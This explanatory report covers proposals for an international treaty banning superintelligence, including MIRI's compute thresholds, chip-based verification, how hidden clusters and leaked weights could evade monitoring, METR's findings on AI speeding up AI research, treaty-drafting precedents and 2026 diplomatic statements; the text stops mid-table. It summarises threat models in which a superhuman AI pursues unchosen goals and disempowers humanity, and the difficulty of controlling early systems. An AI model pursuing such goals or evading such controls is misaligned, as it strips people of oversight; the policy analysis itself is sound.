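# Designing an international plan to prevent superintelligence: who would draft it, enforce it and answer for it

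## What the plan would forbid and the jobs it would create

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence (AI) that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but many leading AI companies say they aim to within a decade, according to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and, more recently, some legislators have asked governments to agree to ban building it until people know how to do so safely. A few of them have drafted such a treaty, borrowing heavily from the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons.

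### Why some people want it prevented

Developers build today's AI systems through an automated training process that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will do in a situation unlike its training. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that a system built this way and far more capable than people could pursue goals nobody chose, and disempower or kill humanity along the way. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned of this outcome for years. One witness told a committee of the House of Commons of Canada that once an AI is good enough to make better AIs, "it might already be too late" to step in.

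Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The MIRI argument does not depend on a majority giving such high odds, because its premise is that no government would tolerate even a 10% risk from, say, a nuclear power station.

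A country that accepts this argument would give up its lead and gain little time if it stopped alone, which is why people who fear the technology ask for a treaty. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not hold back anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. These estimates cover only the time needed to reach the 2025 frontier, and nobody knows how far superintelligence is from there.

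The treaty would have drawbacks, several of which its drafters concede. The world would go without some beneficial AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections could expose secrets, and governments would gain surveillance powers they might abuse.

### From an idea to treaty text

The earliest of the drafts, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), proposed a ban on any AI system whose development took more than a set amount of computing power, or "compute", with national regulation for systems somewhat below that limit. States would promise to negotiate in good faith over an agency to enforce the rules, and until that agency existed they would largely police themselves.

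*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appeared in September 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) with its own council, inspectors and budget. Its drafters offer the text as an illustration and write that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

A month later, on 22 October 2025, a group ranging from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon released a petition to prohibit the development of superintelligence, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI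 Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and their number later passed 71,000. The one-sentence petition doesn't specify who would judge whether the two conditions for lifting the ban had been met.

In November 2025 Scher and colleagues published the second MIRI text, the most detailed of the drafts. The plan would start with the United States and China, which lead in AI, and other states would join them.

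The idea reached legislatures in 2026. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and more than 70 MPs and peers urged the prime minister to back it and seek an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In Canada, members of both houses of Parliament have signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which calls on the country to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime against superintelligence. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in September that would ban superintelligence at home and make international agreements against it US policy (ABC News, 2026, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*).

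Legislators may support a measure that their government does not. The British government opposes Sobel's bill. When 20 countries called for stronger oversight of AI at the United Nations in September 2026, the United States was rejecting any push to regulate AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

The American bill also had trouble defining superintelligence, as any treaty would. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That is a much lower bar than beating humans at everything, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If the definition were set high enough to avoid this objection, inspectors could apply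 it with confidence only to a finished superintelligence, and by then the treaty would have failed.

### What the November 2025 draft forbids

Scher and colleagues define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as an AI so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but the daily running of their agreement would hardly depend on this definition. They set limits on things that inspectors can count, well below the level they consider dangerous. They also add a presumption that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build ASI, so a company could not defend itself by saying that it meant to build something less capable.

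| Activity | Rule in the November 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold) | Banned |
| Training a new model with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with prior approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) | Free |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Holding a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |

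A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Training a model takes a vast number of them, so their total measures the size of the training run. The figure 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they limit the amount of arithmetic used to train it because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training.

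The plan sets its ban a little below the training compute of the leading models when it was written. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model had taken about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, its R1 model about 4×10^24, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5×10^24. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts the largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, which is 500 times the Strict Threshold. It estimates that the training runs of leading language models have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The ban would therefore limit new models to training runs a small fraction of the size developers are used to.

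People could keep using existing models, provided that any large clusters running them were supervised. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the Strict Threshold by mid-2025. Developers had released many of them for anyone to download, so a ban on using them would be impossible to enforce. The plan therefore sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on training them further, to prevent people from turning them into much stronger models.

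The chip rule makes the training rule workable. An H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that can perform almost 10^15 operations a second, and an "H100-equivalent" is that much capacity in chips of any make. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Almost no hobbyist owns that many, though a well-funded university laboratory has about that number. Running at realistic efficiency, 16 H100s would take a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the ban at 10^24. (A run the size of Grok 4's would take them about a thousand years.) Reaching the ban would therefore be impractical for anyone who stays under the chip limit. An owner couldn't avoid the limit by spreading chips over several buildings, because chips that work together over a network count as one cluster.

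These limits leave a gap, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Miotti set the cap at 10^24 FLOP in 2023, and the November draft kept that number in 2025. On that estimate, a training run at the cap in 2025 would match one that needed nine times as much computation in 2023. If the trend continued for long enough, ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous, and inspectors would have to watch those too.

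The draft also restricts research. Parties would have to control or ban work on much better or much cheaper ways of training general-purpose AI, on methods that spread a training run across unmonitored sites, and on more advanced AI chips and ways of making them. Where research is banned, they would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing it. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it does not advance general abilities. Scher and colleagues call research bans "normally a bad idea" but argue that this one is necessary because AI could keep advancing through better methods if only computation were limited.

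The rules control the making of new models much more tightly than the running of existing ones, which is safe only if existing models cannot do much of the research that leads to superintelligence. The whole design depends on that assumption, but it is weaker now than in August 2025, when Scher and colleagues thought that existing models did not obviously seem able to do such research. They also warned that once a model could automate a substantial part of AI development, an agreement would have to control how people run models, which is harder to monitor and more intrusive. Negotiators today would have to reassess the assumption for much stronger models.

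### The usual parts of a treaty body

States that set up a permanent body to oversee a treaty tend to give it three parts. The September 2025 draft follows this pattern closely, and its drafters took the structure and the names from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the global ban on those weapons.

All the states that have accepted the treaty, called the parties, meet in a conference about once a year to settle general policy and adopt the budget. An assembly of that size cannot respond to an emergency, so a smaller Executive Council acts between its meetings. In the September draft, the council has 15 member states, approves inspections and appoints the Director-General, who heads the secretariat. The secretariat is the permanent staff, including the people who would track chips and verify how data centres use them.

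The November draft drops the conference. It keeps an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, and a staff called the Coalition Technical Body. Other parties would have to follow the rules without a vote on them, which is simpler but much less equal.

### Six jobs and one suspected training run

Somebody has to draft the agreement, and somebody has to make decisions under it once it is in force. Checking whether states and companies obey takes technical skill and access to their sites, while enforcement takes economic or military power. After a breach, somebody must also work out who is responsible, which might be a company, its managers or the government that let them proceed. The body that runs the agreement also needs staff, a leader and money.

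The nuclear treaties show that these jobs can go to different institutions. States negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in a United Nations disarmament committee. The inspectors who check compliance come from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which a separate conference had set up years earlier.

An example shows how the work might be divided under the November draft. Suppose an American satellite detects heat from a warehouse in a country that is party to the agreement, and the heat is consistent with several thousand undeclared AI chips. The intelligence service that holds the evidence passes what it is willing to share to the Coalition Technical Body. Another party can demand an explanation, and the host government has five days to respond, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. If the answer is unconvincing, a party can request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice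 visit to a suspected site. The Executive Council decides whether the inspection goes ahead.

If inspectors find a training run above 10^24 FLOP, the host government must halt it, and any punishment of the company falls under that country's own law. If the government itself is behind the project, the Executive Council can demand that it give up the chips, or call for sanctions. But the Council has no customs officers or army, so individual states would have to cut off the trade or, as a last resort, attack the site with cyber or military force. The draft counts such attacks among its "Protective Actions".

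There are good reasons not to give all of these jobs to one institution. The intelligence service may have the best evidence, but its rivals will suspect it of inventing some. Neutral inspectors are easier to believe, but they can't shut down a data centre against a government's will. States that can may have other reasons to want a competitor's data centre destroyed. If the warehouse is in the United States or China, the accused government would hold one of the two seats on the council that has to approve the inspection, and would pay part of the inspectors' wages.

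## What would make such a plan credible

Such a plan is credible to the extent that governments believe it would prevent superintelligence if states adopted it, and that other states would keep to it. A government would need to believe both before joining, but it could believe both and still not want a plan yet. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, and they designed their agreement for a time when both are.

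Supporters of such a plan argue that a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, so a ban has to reach every country. They add that the leading countries don't trust each other, so each must be able to check on the others, which is possible because training a powerful AI takes thousands of scarce and expensive chips. The rules must also be open to revision, in their view, because the technology keeps changing. And since inspections can reveal a violation but not stop it, a state that openly defies the ban must expect a response.

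### Whether a country could gain by cheating

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an early version of the plan, Scher (2025) says that a nuclear arsenal gives a country an advantage over its rivals, but an uncontrollable superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders. Leaders who accept this have no motive to cheat. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draws a comparison with North Korea, whose government broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has not used them on its enemies, because nobody wins a nuclear war.

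How well this holds depends on how likely leaders think extinction is. According to the same page, some state might be reckless enough to go ahead if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, though those odds are far too optimistic. But MIRI also tells governments that even a 10% chance of extinction is intolerable, and 10% is much closer to 5% than to certainty. A government that put the risk at 10% might well want everyone else to stop, but it might not stop itself if it thought it would otherwise become the most powerful country in history.

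Self-interest alone would keep countries to a ban on superintelligence only if their leaders thought that building it would almost certainly end in disaster. Many experts give lower odds than that, and at those odds the ban would also need inspectors and penalties.

### Checking rivals through their chips

Rivals that distrust each other can still agree to inspections. In *The Closing Window*, a later MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to invasive monitoring of each other's nuclear sites. Barnett doubts that leaders would accept the same for AI today. Military data centres are a particular problem because a government with no secret AI project would still have to prove that it had none, possibly by letting a rival's inspectors into a classified building.

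Inspectors would at least have something physical to look for. Scher estimates that about three factories in the world make the processors for AI chips, so monitors could count new processors as they leave the factory. One H100 chip uses about as much electricity as a home, and a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, reports that the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

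Chips that owners have already bought and scattered are harder to find, and Scher calls it "unclear" whether monitors could locate the smaller data centres. Finding most of the chips would not be enough, because, as Barnett notes, the danger comes from the number left untracked, however small their share of the world's total. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach the Strict Threshold, but a hidden site with 5,000 would reach it in two or three days. The same site would complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about three years, which is slow but well within the lifetime of a treaty meant to last decades.

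The chip controls also don't help verify the ban on research, which Scher names as a weak point of the plan. Scher and colleagues are somewhat reassured that, they estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field. A government that gathered the best of them in a secret laboratory would have trouble hiding their disappearance from public life.

### How fast the limits go out of date

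The limits on training depend on a dangerous model needing a lot of computation. Better methods reduce that amount, so how long the plan lasts depends on how fast they improve. If the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, it falls a hundredfold in 4.2 years (log 100 ÷ log 3). A developer could then use 10^22 operations, which require no approval or monitoring, to match a model that takes 10^24 today, the most the plan allows.

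The threefold figure comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and counts only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. Most newer estimates are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examined models from 2023 to 2025, included the later stages of training, and found a yearly fall of 16-fold to 60-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median of about tenfold, but its individual results range from twofold to 400-fold, and it calls the method "quite unreliable". At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives about 1.6-fold when model size and the amount of data are fixed. In August 2026 Barnett gave the range as threefold to 60-fold.

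| Yearly fall in operations needed | Time for a 10^24 result to need only 10^22 | Time for a Grok 4-sized result (5×10^26) to need only 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 9.8 years | 23 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 9.8 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 4.7 years |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years | 3.9 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.6 years |

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure measures how few resources a later developer needs to match what another has already done. It is the right figure for judging how soon a small group could reproduce today's best models out of sight of inspectors, but it is less useful for judging how soon anyone could build a better one.

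The agreement allows for changes to its limits after it takes effect, but revisions would not keep up for long. To maintain the same assurance with a threefold yearly improvement, the parties would have to cut the 16-chip allowance to about five chips after one year and two after the next. By the third year, the allowance would be less than one chip. With a tenfold yearly improvement, it would fall to one or two chips within a year.

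The table therefore shows what happens if the research ban fails. If the ban works, progress slows and the limits last longer. The limits alone might also slow progress somewhat. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and data. If later gains follow the same pattern, developers limited to small runs would gain much less from new methods than the table assumes. But a single discovery can also produce faster progress than the trend. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of seven, about two years' worth of ordinary progress, and the next such discovery might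 come with little warning.

### When AI does the research

The research ban restricts only what people do, and its drafters warned that it would not be enough once existing models could do much of the research themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence of how close that is. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic, a leading AI company, gave it unusual access to internal data.

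*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a METR team spent 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees to estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. They found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from going further over the next year.

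The doubling is a rough estimate. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasons for crediting AI with the speed-up.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, works out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* what a true doubling of the pace of AI progress would imply. A model's ability depends on the computation used to train it and the efficiency of the methods. If computation grows no faster than before and overall progress still doubles, the methods must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and chips for experiments. If the two are equally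 important and the supply of chips does not change, doubling or tripling the pace of discovery takes four to nine times as much labour. A faster pace also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra guesses, with what she calls great uncertainty, that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast.

If methods everywhere improved 2.5 to 3 times as fast as the historical threefold rate, the 4.2 years calculated above would shrink to between 1.4 and 1.7 years.

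Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated research. In early November 2026, the company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company had already met it. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, though it thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

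None of this shows that AI can do the research alone, and the same models would probably help less under the November 2025 draft. Anthropic's researchers have huge numbers of chips for their experiments, and the draft would bar the use of most of those chips to train new models. The company's strongest models also run mainly in large data centres, where the draft would already place inspectors.

But those inspectors would check that nobody trains a large model. To stop people from using an existing model to design a better training method, they would also have to know what people ask it to do. Barnett describes two approaches, detecting forbidden uses such as AI research or letting the chips run only approved models. Either would give inspectors a much closer view of ordinary business than the drafters wanted.

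Controls at large sites would also miss any model whose weights (the numbers that make it up) had leaked or become public. Barnett points out that a model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training also leaves copies on many machines, so a government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that every copy was gone.

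In August 2026 Barnett still considered existing models safe enough to leave running without such controls. METR's findings make that view hard to defend for the strongest models. An agreement adopted today would probably have to supervise some uses of AI from the start, and the longer governments wait, the more models it would have to cover.

Opponents of a long ban can also argue that if AI can speed up AI research in general, it might speed up safety research too, and then a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that this approach needs early AI systems that are either trustworthy or safely under control, and that nobody could be confident of having one. They accept that it might work if companies were much more cautious than they are now, but call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble".

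### Responding to open defiance

If a state expelled the inspectors and started a large training run, the other parties would need a way to stop it. Miotti suggests export controls, sanctions and cooperation between intelligence services. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* goes as far as military force, and cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

Threats like these deter only if others believe them. Barnett acknowledges that leaders might be unwilling to commit to force, but argues that anyone frightened enough to halt their own country's AI development would probably be frightened enough to act against another country's. This is plausible when the defiant state is much weaker than those trying to stop it. The Iranian precedent is of little use if the defiant state is the United States or China, since either could retaliate with nuclear weapons.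 To restrain those two, the plan would have to rely mostly on their own fear of superintelligence and on the knowledge that if one broke the agreement, the other would too.

### Whether a ban is premature

Some researchers doubt that today's AI is on the way to superintelligence. Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, told the VivaTech fair in Paris in June 2026 that language models are useful and already outdo people at translation and some programming tasks, but he sees no way to reach human-level intelligence with them, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. At a summit in India the same year, he questioned whether superintelligence was near, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* reported. Brown University (2026) reports that he regards the language-model approach as essentially a dead end. He thinks progress will come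 instead from "world models", which learn from video, sensor readings and other messy data to predict the results of an action.

If LeCun is right, a treaty now would restrict useful tools to prevent something nobody knows how to build. He has also attacked a much milder restriction, the United States' ban on foreigners using Anthropic's strongest models. He compared it to banning the printing press and said, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no" (TechCentral.ie, 2026).

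Scher answers that nobody knows where the danger begins. He compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where it is sensible to brake before seeing the edge. The argument works only if there is a cliff ahead, and LeCun disputes that there is one for language models. Recent evidence doesn't favour LeCun. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On MIRI's account, language models also need only be good enough at AI research to help people find whatever kind of AI comes next to be dangerous, even if they don't reach human level in everything.

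The plan would face more trouble if LeCun were right about world models. Scher and colleagues expect that AI built on a different principle from today's would need far less computation, and say their agreement would not be robust if such AI succeeded. Somebody might then build a dangerous system on a small cluster while inspectors counted chips in large data centres.

### Lost benefits and new powers

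A ban would also cost people things they would otherwise have had. Barnett lists medical and scientific breakthroughs and the automation of dangerous work among the reasons why the public might oppose it, and expects the opposition to grow as economies come to depend on AI. There is a lot of money at stake as well. Scher compares AI with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which governments agreed to phase out in the 1980s. Those were a market of about $10 billion, whereas Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion in 2025. (One figure is for sales and the other for a company's value on the stock market, so the true gap is smaller than it looks.)

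The drafters reply that people would keep today's AI and could go on developing specialised systems. METR's assessment weakens that reply, because controls on use would take away some of what people were supposed to keep. Barnett says that if rivals did not trust the monitoring at all, they might have to switch off their chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it. People would then lose even the existing benefits. The total loss from a ban is unknown, since it depends on what future AI could have done safely.

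Other critics fear what governments would do with the powers the plan gives them. Governments would gather AI chips in places they can watch, monitor what people train on them, and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers, but they think the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence it could control, one to ten people might end up with unrivalled economic and military power. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control shared by several countries.

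This works better as an argument against racing than as a reassurance about the plan. The concentration of power it describes may never happen, but the surveillance would begin as soon as the treaty came into force, in every member country, including those without independent courts. The surveillance powers would also probably grow. If the research ban failed and methods kept improving, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues themselves call morally undesirable.

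### Licences or a joint laboratory instead

Many people who worry about advanced AI would prefer governments to license it. A regulator would approve only the large projects that met its safety standards, so that the public kept most of the benefits. A country could start now without waiting for others to agree. According to Miotti, the United States has already taken a small step in this direction with voluntary government reviews of new models before release.

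Scher and colleagues object that a regulator would have no standard for applicants to meet, because nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe. Existing tests also often fail to show what a model can do, and a national licence does not bind companies in other countries. Licensing suits governments that are willing to accept more risk. Barnett agrees that such governments could manage with less than the full monitoring system, relying for instance on legal liability and companies' reports about their own safety measures.

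Another alternative is for countries to build advanced AI together. Supporters often call this a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory that more than 20 countries fund jointly. The strictest version is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches humans across all kinds of thinking.) MAGIC would develop advanced AI, and its members would ban everyone else from doing so and share the benefits among themselves.

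A joint laboratory such as MAGIC would remove the pressure to cut corners in order to beat a rival, and it would give states something in return for giving up their own projects. But its scientists would know no more than anyone else about how to control a superintelligence, and a mistake there would be as deadly as a mistake anywhere else. To make MAGIC the only developer, governments would also have to find the world's chips and stop everyone else from using them for large training runs, just as they would under a ban.

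The proposals for a ban and for a joint laboratory therefore partly overlap. Scher and colleagues name a globally monitored AI project as one possible condition for lifting their ban, once researchers have spent years showing that they can solve safety problems. They disagree with supporters of an immediate joint laboratory about whether such a project should start building before then.

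## Which body would draft the agreement

Governments that wanted a ban or a joint laboratory would first need a written agreement, and the choice of drafter affects which governments join. Campaigners have published several drafts, but no international body has begun to negotiate one.

### From a draft to a binding treaty

Anyone can draft an agreement, because drafting only means putting proposed rules into words. MIRI's staff, who represent no government, have written a whole treaty. Negotiation starts when governments bargain over a text, usually one that a few of them have prepared. Diplomats say these few "hold the pen", which gives them an advantage because the other governments have to win support for each change.

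The negotiating states adopt the treaty's final wording by consensus, which means that none of them objects, or by a vote. The treaty does not bind a state until that state ratifies it, or formally agrees to be bound, under its own constitution. In the United States, the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty.

A treaty can be drafted, negotiated and adopted and still not take effect. The UN General Assembly adopted a ban on nuclear test explosions in 1996 by 158 votes to 3. The United States signed it the day it opened for signature, but the Senate refused its consent three years later. China also signed but has never ratified it. The ban is still not in force because both countries, among others, must ratify it first.

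### Five routes to a finished text

| Treaty | Who held the pen | Time to a final text | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The United States and the Soviet Union | Almost 3 years from the first American draft | France and China until 1992; India, Israel and Pakistan to this day |
| Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (1956) | The United States, then a group of 12 governments | Almost 3 years from the first proposal | Communist China, which had no invitation and joined in 1984 |
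| Chemical Weapons Convention (1992) | A standing forum of about 40 states | 12 years | Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | The Costa Rican president of a UN conference | Under 7 months from the vote to negotiate | All nine nuclear-armed states and most of their allies |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Austria, in a coalition that Canada led | Under a year | The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan |

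The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the first drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They jointly chaired an 18-nation disarmament committee in Geneva. The United States submitted a draft there in 1965, and the Soviet Union submitted its own to the UN General Assembly a few weeks later. They then disagreed for two years over whether the United States could share control of nuclear weapons with its European allies. After the two countries settled this, they submitted identical drafts in August 1967, and the General Assembly endorsed the finished treaty less than ten months later. During those months, countries without nuclear weapons secured more in return for forgoing them, including stronger promises of help with civilian nuclear power and a commitment by the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament.

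The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) grew from a speech by President Eisenhower in December 1953. American officials worked on its statute with seven friendly governments, and in early 1956 they brought in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil. These 12 agreed on a text in about seven weeks. A conference of 81 states at UN headquarters spent another five weeks on it and adopted it unanimously. India, one of the 12, was the leading critic of the inspection rules, and the argument over them went on almost until the vote. The statute was still easier to agree on than a ban would be, because a country could join the agency without giving anything up.

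The Chemical Weapons Convention was negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva where any member can block a decision. Its working group started in 1980. Progress was slow until 1987, when the Soviet Union accepted challenge inspections, and in 1992 the German chairman, Adolf von Wagner, produced a compromise on passages that had been disputed for years. The long negotiation produced very wide support. The United States and Russia, which had the largest stockpiles, both joined, and only four UN members have not. But the forum has not produced a treaty since. It came close with the ban on nuclear tests, but India blocked the text and Australia took it to the UN General Assembly instead.

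Supporters of a complete ban on nuclear weapons chose to negotiate it at a UN General Assembly conference because no single state could block them there. The Assembly voted 113 to 35 in December 2016 to hold the conference. The conference's president, Elayne Whyte Gómez, wrote the draft, and after about four weeks of talks the delegates adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1. No nuclear-armed state took part, and none has given up a weapon because of the treaty.

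Canada went outside the UN after consensus talks in 1996 had produced only mild limits on landmines. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments that wanted a total ban to return to Ottawa 14 months later and sign a treaty. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and stayed out when the others refused. More than 160 states have joined the treaty. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left it, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined.

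The two fastest of these five negotiations went ahead without the biggest military powers, though five cases are too few to prove a rule. The Non-Proliferation Treaty moved almost as fast once the superpowers agreed. Most of its delay came from getting them to agree, and a different forum might not have shortened that much.

Delay would matter more for AI than it did for chemical weapons, whose ingredients hardly changed during the talks. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, as MIRI's drafters assume, it falls 27-fold in three years and more than 500,000-fold in 12. A limit on training computation set in the first draft would be useless by the time a consensus forum finished. Negotiators would have to put the numbers in an annex that is easier to change than the main text.

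### What governments asked for in the autumn of 2026

Norway and Finland launched a leaders' statement on 21 September 2026, in the week that presidents and prime ministers gather at the UN. The full text is on the website of the President of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). ("Frontier" models are the most capable ones at any given time.) The leaders make three requests:

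1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted testing.
3. UN member states should build on the mechanisms they already have and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and call governments together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

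The third request comes closest to a treaty body, but it is much weaker than anything in the MIRI drafts because "explore creating" commits nobody to create anything. Under the November 2025 draft, a training run above the Strict Threshold is a breach that the host government must stop, whereas under the September Call, a model that crossed a threshold would lead to a meeting. The leaders also don't say who should write the institution's founding text.

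The number of signatories varies with the date and with what is counted. At the launch, the President of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) reported 22 leaders from 20 countries. Two of the 22 were Finnish, and one, Ursula von der Leyen, signed for the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission. The launch list includes Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Russia, India, Japan, Britain and France are not on it. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted France's absence in its headline.

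On 22 September, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published that week by the Future of Life Institute. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, repeated the position at the Security Council the next day, saying that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to build new global governance around it.

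Kratsios spoke after three AI executives had asked the Council for help. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Council that badly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity. Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." The third executive was Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which distributes open models. Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. These measures would let his company continue its work under supervision, whereas the MIRI drafts would stop most of it.

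The Paris Declaration followed on 9 November, when President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video. Companies signed it as well as governments, which is unusual for a diplomatic text. The version in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains three sets of commitments. The signatories will develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish non-sensitive findings. Developers will disclose known risks and build in ways to shut a model down, including during training. All signatories will share information about serious incidents and explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

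Under the declaration, "competent national authorities" set or recognise the safety standards, so each government keeps control of its own companies. The signatories mention the September Call as groundwork but do not take up its proposal for an institution. The published versions differ slightly. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the areas where the signatories see an urgent need for results, but the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits the word from the same sentence.

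| Published list | States | Companies |
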